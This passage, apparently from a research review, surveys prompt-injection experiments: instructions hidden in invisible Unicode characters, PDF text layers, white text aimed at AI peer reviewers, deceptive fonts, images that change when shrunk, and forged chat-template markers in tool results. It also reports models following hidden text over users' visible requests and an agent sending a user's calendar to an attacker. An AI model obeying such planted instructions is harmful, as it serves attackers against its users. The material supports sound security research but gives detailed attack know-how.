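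Results differed sharply between providers' models. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. When given a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and between 48% and 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves concludes that Anthropic's models follow instructions in tag characters more often, but across all conditions Haiku 4.5 complied slightly more often with zero-width text (27.5%) than with tag characters (22.5%).

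Graves suspects differences in tokenizers or training data. Lack of skill seems an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.2, since a model that can write a program to convert binary can also write one to subtract. The tag characters may not have reached it intact. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI removes these characters from messages to ChatGPT, but Graves used the developer interface, which may handle them differently.

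Compared with milder wording, an order to ignore previous instructions lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet 4. The order always came with complete decoding rules, while the results for the milder wording seem to include the runs with no hint or a partial one. Because this difference favours the order, the two decreases are more convincing, and the increase for Sonnet 4 may be due to the better hints.

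### Obedience without a hint

Aiersilan and colleagues got results quite different from Graves's unhinted results, which, if they held everywhere, would make invisible text a minor danger to most users. They built a tool for teachers that uses tag characters to hide an instruction in the text of an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the chatbot also receives the hidden instruction to start its reply with a short reminder about academic honesty and end it with a fixed code word.

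On August 5, 2026, they tried this six times each on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash through the developers' interfaces, without warning the models that the text contained anything hidden. All three produced the code word every time.

Another test added a visible request for no reminders and no closing line. Gemini 3.6 Flash then left out the code word, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave it in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five. The reasoning displayed in Grok's web version included a mention of the conflict and a decision to follow the invisible text. Telling the models to disregard any instructions inside the pasted material worked much better. The injection then succeeded in at most one of six trials for any model.

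Two other models behaved differently when Aiersilan and colleagues tested them through their chat products. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't react, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI removing the hidden characters before they reached the model. Claude Opus 5 decoded the hidden text unaided, told the user about it, summarised its instructions and said it had not acted on them.

Newer models might be better at decoding, but that can't explain all of the disagreement with Graves. In an earlier round of tests, Aiersilan and colleagues rated Claude 4 as obeying every time, while Graves found that two Claude 4 models almost never complied without tools or hints. The earlier ratings also draw on other people's reports, so they are weaker evidence than the August trials.

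The tasks may explain more. A model can add a reminder and a code word and still do the assignment, but to follow Graves's hidden text it had to answer the visible question wrongly. Graves also demanded the hidden answer alone, while Aiersilan and colleagues accepted the code word anywhere in the reply. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. An attacker, though, may well want the easier behavior, where an agent finishes the user's task and does one extra thing.

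Both experiments put the hidden text in the user's own message, where a model normally follows instructions under the instruction hierarchy. Neither experiment measures how often an agent would follow the same hidden text in a stranger's email that arrived as tool output.

A search of research preprints found no controlled test of invisible instructions on the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The newest available trials, from August, are small.

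### Invisible text with no message

Invisible characters can influence a model even when they don't decode to any text. Gao and colleagues added hundreds of invisible characters called variation selectors to a prompt. They repeatedly changed ten at a time, keeping any change that made the reply more likely to start with a chosen word. An attacker using this method needs to see the probabilities a model assigns to its next word, which is easy with open models.

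In the injection test, four older open models received a user request to judge the sentiment of a text, along with a visible injected instruction to label a message as spam or not spam. Without selectors, three models never did the injected task and the fourth did it in 12% of cases. With the optimised selectors, all four did it in all 50 cases.

This result is weaker than it looks because Gao and colleagues chose the selectors to make "Spam" the first word of the reply, so a model could appear to carry out the injected task just by producing that word. The test still shows that invisible characters can change a model's answer, even when they contain nothing to decode.

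### Decoding without acting

Schwarz scored decoding and acting separately, which shows the gap between them. The tests, from August and September 2025, covered three commercial models without tools, with 100 trials per model for each version. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of trials in which the model recovered the hidden text, and the second is the percentage in which it then acted on it.

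| Disguise and setting | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 in a riddle | 100 / 35 | 100 / 8 | 99 / 24 |
| Base64 in a code-analysis task | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Leetspeak in a code comment | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Letters scattered through filler | 100 / 79 | 31 / 2 | 85 / 35 |
| Shifted alphabet, malware named | 85 / 38 | 4 / 3 | 42 / 0 |
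| Shifted alphabet, malware paraphrased | 87 / 56 | 84 / 4 | 98 / 4 |

For Base64, acting meant doing anything beyond the decoding the prompt asked for. In the filler and shifted-alphabet tests, it meant writing the file-encrypting or self-copying program that the hidden text described.

The Base64 tests give the clearest comparison, because Schwarz kept the encoded text the same and changed only the task around it. All three models decoded the text almost every time in both settings. They sometimes treated the decoded text as an instruction when it was presented as a riddle, but never did so in 300 trials when it was presented as code to analyse. The difference came from the setting, and an attacker who controls a whole document can control much of that setting.

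The shifted alphabet cipher moves each letter three places along. GPT-4o recovered the text in 42% of trials when the text named a type of malware and in 98% when it described the same thing in other words. Gemini's rate rose from 4% to 84%. The cipher was the same, so the models could probably decode both versions. They may have avoided the dangerous sentence, in which case the decoding score partly measures avoidance as well as ability.

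The user supplied all the encoded text and, in the cipher tests, openly told the model to decode and then execute it. These results are therefore stronger evidence about requests that users disguise to get past safety training than about instructions planted by third parties.

### Encoded commands against security agents

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested encodings in text that an agent fetched from an outside source. They targeted CAI, a framework whose agents look for weaknesses in other people's servers and can run commands. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. The researchers set up a hostile web server, sent the agent to examine it and tried 14 attacks ten times each.

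Commands encoded in Base64, two similar notations or a letter-shifting cipher succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, and attacks using look-alike characters succeeded in 17 of 20. In the Base64 example, CAI wrapped the page in an instruction to treat it as data, but the agent still took the encoded string for evidence of a security flaw, decoded it with an ordinary command-line program and prepared to run the result. Running it would have given the attacker control of the agent's machine, but the researchers intercepted the command.

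Commands with no encoding worked in all 20 attempts. These commands differed from the encoded ones, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it gives no sign that encoding made the agent easier to fool. Encoding helps the attacker by getting past filters that look for dangerous commands. The attack was also easier than it would be against an email assistant, because an agent that hunts for security flaws has good reason to decode suspicious strings and run commands.

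In the examples that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning print, only the command is encoded, and the text persuading the agent to run it is in plain English. An attacker who can't write the system prompt can therefore still put a hint in the page itself. Graves didn't test hints placed there, so the near-zero rates for unhinted models don't rule out this kind of attack. But a hint in plain English makes the attack less covert, since a filter can read it as easily as the model can.

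## Experiments with document formats and prompt templates

An attacker can hide instructions in a document without using unusual characters. Many file formats store text separately from the directions for displaying it, so a file can contain a sentence in ordinary English that doesn't appear on the page. A model that receives the extracted text then reads a sentence that its user can't see.

Formats also cause trouble when a document contains the characters that the prompt around it uses as structure.

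### Text missing from the printed page

A PDF can contain drawing instructions, which determine how the page looks, and a layer of text that software can search and copy. The two don't have to match. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) used such a mismatch to test two AI assistants, Claude and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent).

Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page. Each showed five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained a sixth problem, the equation $t^2 - 11t + 24 = 0$. Howard also added a request for the AI to name its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*, and swapped the order of two questions. Each assistant received each file in a fresh session, with a request for a complete worked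 answer sheet and no mention of hidden text.

Neither assistant added a sixth problem to the clean quiz. Given the altered quiz, both correctly solved the hidden sixth problem. They didn't act on the more unusual requests, and they answered the visible questions in their printed order. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the sixth problem was in the text layer but not on the page. Codex wrote on its answer sheet that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, and then solved the hidden problem.

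The rule against taking instructions from data doesn't determine whether an assistant should answer the sixth problem. The user had asked for answers to whatever the quiz contained, and an extra algebra problem looks like part of a quiz, whereas a request for a signature looks like someone else's command. An assistant could leave the problem out only by deciding that the user meant the printed page and not the file. Howard ran each combination of assistant and quiz only once and couldn't see how either assistant extracted the text, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

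### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Larger experiments have used peer review, where the model's output ends in a recommendation that researchers can count. A reviewer may give a paper to a chatbot, although many journals forbid this. An author who expects that can add a request for praise in white text on a white page. Software that extracts the text usually discards the colour, so the model receives the request as an ordinary sentence. People have already tried such tricks outside the laboratory. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports a case in a research paper, and Techdirt reports cases in US court filings.

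Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,600 trials, in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*. They hid instructions in papers published before November 2022 at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones.

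A model might praise a good paper without any hidden text, so it helps to test flawed papers too. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, wrote four versions of a urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws, and ran every condition 30 times on three small models. The models never recommended acceptance without hidden text, but they did so nearly every time when the paper included a sentence in white text that called the article excellent and recommended acceptance.

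The hidden sentence also made the models worse at finding flaws. They identified all the planted flaws in 18.9% of reviews of the clean files but only 8.5% of reviews of the altered ones. Asking for a strict review did not help two of the models, which still recommended acceptance every time. The third, GPT-4o mini, almost never recommended outright acceptance under the strict prompt, but it asked for only minor revisions to every paper and gave higher scores than before. The three models were already old when Choi and colleagues published their study.

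Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tried to reverse models' recommendations on medical manuscripts with hidden text. In July and August 2025, they had four models review 180 manuscripts. When a model recommended acceptance, they hid a request for rejection in that manuscript, and vice versa, then ran the review again. A third run kept the hidden text but used a prompt telling the model to disregard any recommendation in the manuscript and to report it.

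| Model | Changed its recommendation | Changed it despite the warning | Reported the hidden text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

DeepSeek accepted 177 of the 180 clean manuscripts, but rejected all 177 once they contained the hidden request. With the warning, it often reported the hidden request and then followed it. Without the warning, only Claude refused to review any of the altered manuscripts, and it refused 19.

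Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warning the models does not meaningfully help, since the overall share of decisions that changed fell only from 84.4% to 76.8%. But the models had accepted most of the clean manuscripts, so in 643 of the 720 trials the hidden text asked for rejection, which a dishonest author would never want. In the other 77 trials, it asked for acceptance. The results for those trials add up to 58 successes without the warning and 31 with it, a fall from 75% to 40%.

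The warning seems to have helped a good deal against hidden requests for acceptance, which are the attack that authors have a reason to try. It may also have made the models harsher in general, which would lower the success rate of requests for acceptance and keep up the rate for requests for rejection. The experiment did not include a run with the warning and no hidden text, which would have shown whether this happened. The sample is also small, with 77 trials, 32 of them on Claude.

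In the trials by Aiersilan and colleagues, telling models to disregard instructions in pasted text cut the injection's success rate to at most one in six. Those models were newer, and they only had to leave out a code word, whereas a reviewer's recommendation is a matter of judgement. A hidden opinion might sway it even when the model isn't deliberately obeying.

Some evidence also comes from the AI tools that reviewers were using in 2026. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who were improperly using AI. They caught hundreds, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), but this doesn't give a success rate because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI and weren't caught. NeurIPS also hid instructions, which told the AI to include certain telltale phrases.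 One NeurIPS reviewer noticed the trap after converting the PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible.

Success rates for instructions in web pages can be much lower. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that models complied at most 8% of the time. Compliance was highest among smaller models that received a page as plain text. It fell when the software preserved the page's structure, probably because plain text can lose the clues that a sentence came from a comment or a hidden part of the page.

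### A font that deceives the person

In the peer-review attack, the person sees a harmless page and the model receives the harmful text. Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, describes a web page that does the reverse.

A font defines the shape a browser draws for each character. LayerX made a font that draws the wrong shapes, which makes it a substitution cipher, and used it on a web page. The page's code contained a harmless story about a video game and a short run of apparent gibberish. On screen, the font turned the gibberish into readable instructions and the story into gibberish, which the page shrank to one pixel and coloured to match the background. Anyone who followed the instructions would have given an attacker control of their computer.

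In December 2025, LayerX asked 11 AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, whether the page was safe, as a cautious visitor might. All of them answered that it posed no security concern. Prompts designed to help them find the threat didn't change the result.

The underlying fault in this attack is parser disagreement. The assistant checks the text in the page's code without accounting for the font, but the person acts on the text that the browser draws. This isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the attacker gives the model no instruction and the model does what its user asked.

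Paz's claim that this attack can target every AI system goes beyond the test, in which all 11 assistants read the page's code without rendering the page. An assistant that worked from a screenshot would see the same instructions as the visitor and could judge them. Microsoft was the only vendor to fix the problem fully. Google first accepted the report and later closed it, while most of the others said it was out of scope because the attack depends on tricking a person.

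### Images that change when software shrinks them

Instructions can also be in images, since many models can read text in them. Software often shrinks a large image before the model receives it. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images in which an instruction appears only after the image is shrunk.

The simplest way to shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height is to keep only one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can write an instruction by changing only those. At least 15 of every 16 pixels stay the same, so a person may not notice the change, but the model receives only the pixels the attacker chose.

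Other methods blend neighbouring pixels. One common method, bicubic interpolation, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones, giving some more weight than others. Trail of Bits' tool takes a picture with large dark areas and adjusts the pixels there, mainly those with the most weight. It chooses the adjustments by least squares to make the shrunken image as close as possible to the one the attacker wants. When the picture is shrunk, the dark area turns red and black lettering shows up against it.

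The attacker has to know how the target system shrinks images, because the details vary between methods and software libraries. Trail of Bits worked this out by giving each system test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examining the distortions.

In one demonstration, Trail of Bits connected Google's command-line assistant, Gemini CLI, to Zapier, a service that links online accounts. The default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user. When the user uploaded the picture, the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. Similar attacks worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and several other products. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the attack was possible in 2025 but not how reliable it was. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*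 (2025), a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, extended the idea to other processing steps, including changes to audio.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that the software never has to shrink images, and showing the user the changed version if it must alter one. The user could then check the same image that the model interprets, which is the first of the two conditions for a safe standard form. Vertex AI Studio, one of the affected products, displayed the full-size image while the model received the smaller one. But a preview only helps if somebody looks at it, and Trail of Bits considers it a stronger defence to require the user's explicit approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call.

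### Data that contains the prompt's own markers

Developers usually write prompts as templates, with fixed instructions and a slot that a program called a templating engine fills with a document or a customer's message. Handlebars, one widely used engine, was designed for web pages. If the developer puts two braces on each side of the slot's name, Handlebars escapes the inserted text, replacing angle brackets, quotation marks and a few other characters with harmless codes. With three braces on each side, it inserts the text unchanged.

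*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether escaping designed for web pages also protects prompts, where different characters may be dangerous. The attacker controlled only the text in the template's slot and used it to forge the start of a new, more authoritative message.

Rashidi compared a plain instruction with no markers and six families of role markers: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 formats, OpenAI's ChatML, XML tags, Markdown headings, and speaker names followed by a colon, as in older Anthropic prompts. Before trying the markers on any model, Rashidi passed them through Handlebars to see which came out unchanged.

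The 16 scenarios covered tasks such as email triage, translation and code review. Each prompt contained a secret and an order never to reveal it. One attack told the model to abandon its task and output a particular code word, and another told it to reveal the secret. With both ways of filling the slot, three repetitions, four models and a set of controls with no attack, there were 5,760 trials, which cost $1.63 in total. The controls never produced a code word or a secret.

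GPT-4o mini gave the most informative results, because it was neither immune to the attacks nor helpless against them. These are its rates for the code-word attack:

| Marker family | Built with | Markers that survive escaping | Success, unescaped | Success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain instruction) | – | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | Hashes | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Speaker names | Colons | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
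| Llama 2 | Square and angle brackets | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | Angle brackets | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | Angle brackets | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | Angle brackets | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

Handlebars escaping removes every marker that depends on angle brackets but leaves hashes, colons and square brackets unchanged. For the Markdown and speaker-name families, the attack text is identical with and without escaping, so the success rates are too. Escaping lowers the success rates in the angle-bracket rows, most clearly for Llama 3.

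The XML attack still worked 75% of the time after escaping. Escaping breaks the tags but leaves the attacker's command in plain English, and a plain command worked on this model about 90% of the time. A model trained on many web pages may also recognise an escaped tag as a tag.

The table is less useful for comparing families. Rashidi used each family's markers for the developer's part of the prompt as well as the attacker's, so the prompts differ in more than the attack. Each percentage also comes from the same 16 scenarios run three times, with the randomness in the model's replies set as low as possible. The repetitions therefore add little information, and Rashidi does not claim that the difference for any single family is statistically significant.

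Which model the developer had chosen mattered far more than escaping. The averages over all seven families were:

| Model | Code word, unescaped | Code word, escaped | Secret, unescaped | Secret, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack, with or without escaping. Model age doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-4.1 mini did worse than the older GPT-4o mini. None of the models showed a statistically significant difference on the attack on the secret, although Rashidi argues that this attack shows the effect of escaping more clearly because its success rates were further from 100%. The evidence for escaping therefore comes mainly from the code-word results for GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

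All four models were small or old by the time of the study in June 2026, and the way Rashidi sent the prompts probably made the attacks easier. Rashidi sent each filled template as a single user message containing the developer's instructions, the secret and the attacker's text, as some applications do. No genuine role marker separated the developer's text from the attacker's, so even perfect role tracking wouldn't have helped. An application that sends its instructions in a system message and the document separately might do much better, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

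Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on, since it has no downside, and also neutralising the markers that the prompt's own format uses. Even that may not be enough, because the attacker's markers always matched the template's in these trials. It is unclear whether a model would accept a forged speaker name and colon inside a prompt that uses angle brackets. If so, the developer would have to neutralise every format the model has learned to recognise, including those made of ordinary words and colons.

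The single user message may also have made forged markers look less dangerous, because they reached the models as ordinary text. Rashidi expects a marker that survives escaping to do more damage in software that converts such strings into reserved tokens, as the library Willison tested does by default.

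## Experiments with forged message markers

Rashidi's forged markers reached the models as ordinary text inside a single user message. Attackers have a better opportunity with agents, because agents' conversations are already divided into messages with different levels of authority. If an email contains text that looks like the end of a tool result and the start of a user message, the model may follow the instructions after it as if the user had typed them.

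In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four older open models two questions in the same user message. On average, the models slightly favoured the first question. When the researchers put another user marker between the questions, the models favoured the second one about 95.6% of the time and mostly ignored the first. This is reasonable if the marker is genuine, since a chatbot should answer the latest message, but an attacker who can forge a marker can make their own text appear to be the latest message.

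### Forged messages in tool results

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested forged messages on two sets of agent tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Their plain attack was an order to ignore all previous instructions, followed by the attacker's command. The forged version used the same words but put the order in a fake system message and the command in a fake user message, both formatted with the target model's own chat template.

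One experiment covered nine models, six of which have public chat templates. For those six, the plain attack succeeded on average in 5.2% of AgentDojo cases, and the version with forged message markers in 32.1%. On InjecAgent, forging the markers roughly tripled the average success rate, from 15.1% to 45.9%.

Chang and colleagues also tried forging whole conversations. Attackers often persuade a chatbot gradually, over several messages, but someone who plants text in a web page gets only one chance. Forged markers let the attacker write both sides of the conversation in advance. In one example, a fake user asks what a payment requires, a fake assistant explains that it needs the user's phone model for a compatibility check, and the fake user then asks for a payment that includes the phone model. GPT-4.1 wrote a seven-turn conversation like this for each malicious instruction, and the researchers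 checked the conversations by hand.

The table shows success rates for a single command and for the invented conversation, each with and without forged markers. The conversation without markers was a script with plain labels such as "user:".

| Model and test | Command, plain | Command, forged markers | Conversation, plain | Conversation, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, AgentDojo | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
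| GPT-oss-120b, AgentDojo | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, AgentDojo | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5, AgentDojo | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
| Kimi K2, AgentDojo | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2, AgentDojo | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |
| Average, AgentDojo | 5.2% | 32.1% | 20.0% | 39.0% |
| Average, InjecAgent | 15.1% | 45.9% | 7.7% | 52.3% |

Forged markers helped the attacker in every row. The conversation made the forged attack much stronger on Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 but weaker on Kimi K2 and Llama 4, and its length made little difference to the success rate. The persuasion therefore seems to matter less than the markers, except on Qwen3 and Grok-2, where even the plain script worked better than a single command with forged markers.

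Some attacks also forged the start of the model's own reasoning or of a tool call. This usually made them succeed more often, and a forged tool call raised the attack success rate against GLM-4.5 on AgentDojo from 20.3% to 36.0%. The attacks also tended to disrupt the user's task, which might alert the user. Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of user tasks under the plain attack but only 35.0% when the command had forged markers.

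### Borrowed templates and Grok-2

An attacker often doesn't know which model an agent uses, and companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish the templates of their commercial models. Chang and colleagues therefore tried each public template on other models. On AgentDojo, the template of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's template raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. But most borrowed templates did worse than plain text on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

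Using the wrong template could also make the attack less successful on open models. Llama 4 followed the plain command in 50.1% of InjecAgent cases, but in only 14.0% to 40.5% when the command came in another model's template. Other models' templates worked better the more closely they resembled the target's own, as measured by comparing a model's internal representations of the two. An attacker can avoid choosing a template by combining the markers of many templates in one message. This worked better than the plain command on all three models tested.

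Chang and colleagues infer that commercial models use templates similar to those of open models in the same families, but the evidence only loosely supports this. On InjecAgent, for example, the template of Google's Gemma 3 worked far better on Grok-3 (50.9%) than Grok-2's template did (19.7%). A model may also have learned to recognise other companies' formats from its training data.

On InjecAgent, forged markers raised the attack success rate against Grok-2 only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Grok-2's template marks each message with little more than an ordinary word for the speaker, a colon and a simple separator. Chang and colleagues suggest that such weak markers give a forged message little authority. This is plausible, but on AgentDojo the same markers raised the success rate from 6.1% to 19.3%, a gain not much smaller than Llama 4's. The explanation is therefore supported only by one model's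 results on one of the two benchmarks.

The *ChatInject* experiments do not show why forged markers work. A marker can influence a model through its text, which resembles the start of a message, or through the reserved token that the tokenizer may convert that text into. Chang and colleagues used hosted models, so they couldn't observe which tokens the models received. When they replaced the markers' letters with look-alike characters, the success rates on three models fell to about those of the plain command, but the substitution changed both the text and the tokens.

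### Same text, different tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* by running open models on their own server, where they could choose the tokens directly. (Yan Zhan led this work, and Qiusi Zhan led InjecAgent.) Qwen3's start marker, like the Phi-3-mini marker that Willison tested, can be encoded as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones without changing the text.

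In each case, the attacker controlled one tool result. The forged text ended the tool message, opened a system message containing the attacker's command, and then started a new user message. Zhan and colleagues prepared three versions of every prompt:

- **Reserved:** The forged markers became reserved tokens, which is what happens by default.
- **Split:** The same markers became ordinary tokens.
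- **Matched:** The markers became reserved tokens, and some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result were broken into smaller pieces.

The matched version was necessary because splitting the markers also makes the prompt longer, by 7 to 33 tokens depending on the model. Breaking up other words adds exactly the same number, so the matched and split versions have the same text and the same length. They differ in whether the markers are reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues call the resulting difference in attack success rate (ASR) the identity gap:

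$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{matched}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{split}}$$

They ran 400 "direct harm" and 400 "data stealing" cases from InjecAgent at least three times on each model. An attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's tool in its next reply. The first five columns of figures below are for direct harm, and the last column gives the gap for data stealing. Gaps are in percentage points.

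| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | No markers | Gap | Gap, data stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |

For Llama 3.1, the gap between 97.8 and 39.7 is 58.2 points when calculated from the unrounded figures, so reserved tokens made the difference in about 233 of the 400 cases. The extra length had little effect, since the reserved and matched versions were less than half a point apart. Forged markers that were split worked less well for the attacker than no markers at all.

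For Qwen3-8B, the gap is 8.1 points (83.4% versus 75.3%), or about 32 cases. Split markers still raised the success rate from 20.4% to 75.3%, so most of the attack's strength came from their text. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate on Qwen3-8B by 39 points but changed the other models' rates by less than 10.

Qwen3-8B's gap of 8.1 points depends partly on the forged text. With two other arrangements of fake messages, its gap was −0.3 and 18.8 points, while Llama's stayed between 54 and 62 points. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points with the original arrangement.

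A high success rate in the reserved version isn't really the model's mistake, because the serving software uses the reserved marker to signal a new message. Even Edelman and colleagues' two-layer network would accept the forged marker, since their proof assumes that messages contain no reserved tokens. The identity gap therefore mostly measures the damage done by software that allows reserved tokens inside messages. The split rate measures how often the model fails when the software keeps them out. GLM-4.5 had the lowest split rate in this experiment, and Qwen3-8B had the highest.

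The gap also appeared in AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the agent completes the attacker's whole task. Across 409 task pairs, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 8.1 and 18.0 in the direct-harm cases. Llama 3.1's gap fell to 12.4 points on AgentDojo's banking tasks, partly because the attack succeeded less often there to begin with. Splitting the markers cut the attack's success rate from 22.5% to 6.7%.

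### Replacing the marker's vector

A model looks up each token number in a table to get a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and calculates with that vector. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a forged marker's effect comes from its vector by changing only the vectors at the markers' positions and leaving all the tokens in place.

They tried three replacements: the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell the marker, the vector of the ordinary token closest to the reserved one, and the vector of an unrelated reserved token, which in Llama's case normally marks a call to a built-in tool.

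| Vector at the marker's position | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of its ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| Nearest ordinary token | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Another reserved token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| For comparison, the split version | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama, the nearest ordinary token worked as well as the genuine marker. The model apparently responds to tokens with roughly the right kind of vector, including ordinary ones, rather than to one particular token. The Qwen3-8B results are harder to interpret because they all lie within 10 points of each other, but there too an unrelated reserved token preserved the full effect.

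The theory of role tracking didn't anticipate this weakness. A proof can treat "genuine marker" as a yes-or-no property, but a trained network represents it as a position in a continuous space, where an attacker may find nearby positions. However, an attacker can't change a model's vectors directly, and this experiment covered only two models.

### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Developers first train a base model to continue text and then tune it to follow instructions in conversations. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions to find out when in training the preference for reserved markers arises. Base models don't end their turns properly, so the researchers couldn't count completed tool calls. Instead, they made each model start a tool call and compared how strongly it favoured the attacker's tool over the user's.

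The experiments measured this preference in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 1 to a difference in logits multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the identity gap in these units. A positive gap means that the model favoured the attacker's tool more with reserved markers than with split ones.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
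| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Reserved markers cut the odds that Qwen3-8B would choose the attacker's tool by about a third before tuning and roughly doubled them afterwards. Zhan and colleagues suggest that because reserved markers appear during tuning only where a message really begins, the model learns to treat their vectors as a sign that new instructions may follow. Developers want the model to learn this, and it is dangerous only when outsiders can produce the same signal.

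Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched this off, its identity gap on direct-harm cases grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. The success rate rose slightly for attacks with reserved markers but fell from 75.3% to 35.8% for those with split markers, mainly because the model more often called no tool. Qwen3-8B seems to have needed reasoning to recognise a fake message as a message from its text, and it then obeyed it. Reasoning often helps models spot attacks, but here it made split-marker attacks more successful.

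The same change raised Qwen3-32B's gap from 17.6 to 34.7 points but barely affected GLM-4.5's, because split markers rarely worked on that model even with reasoning.

### An earlier test that found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had reached the opposite conclusion, that the attack depends on text shaped like a tag and not on reserved tokens. They built a program that searches for effective forged templates, then altered successful ones to find out why they worked. On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers into single characters lowered the measured probability of the target tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the angle brackets with HTML codes lowered it to 46.29%, and removing the brackets lowered it to 0.05%.

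Zhan and colleagues applied the same character-by-character splitting to their own cases. In complete runs on Qwen3-8B, it lowered the attack's success rate by about 54 percentage points compared with a matched control. They then tried to reproduce the earlier measurement by making the model start a tool call and measuring the probability that it would name the attacker's tool. Splitting barely changed this probability on Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 99.998% to 99.860%, but on Llama 3.1 it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

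Their explanation is that the probability on Qwen3-8B was too close to 100% for a weaker attack to show up. Their measurement method probably matters too, because a model that has to start a tool call immediately can't reason first or decide not to call a tool, and a split marker could fail at either point.

The reconstruction isn't exact. Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of generating the token that opens the target call, which isn't quite the same as naming the attacker's tool. They also optimised their forged templates, while Zhan and colleagues used a fixed one. Still, the complete runs are better evidence, because they record what the agent would have done.

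### When the reserved token matters
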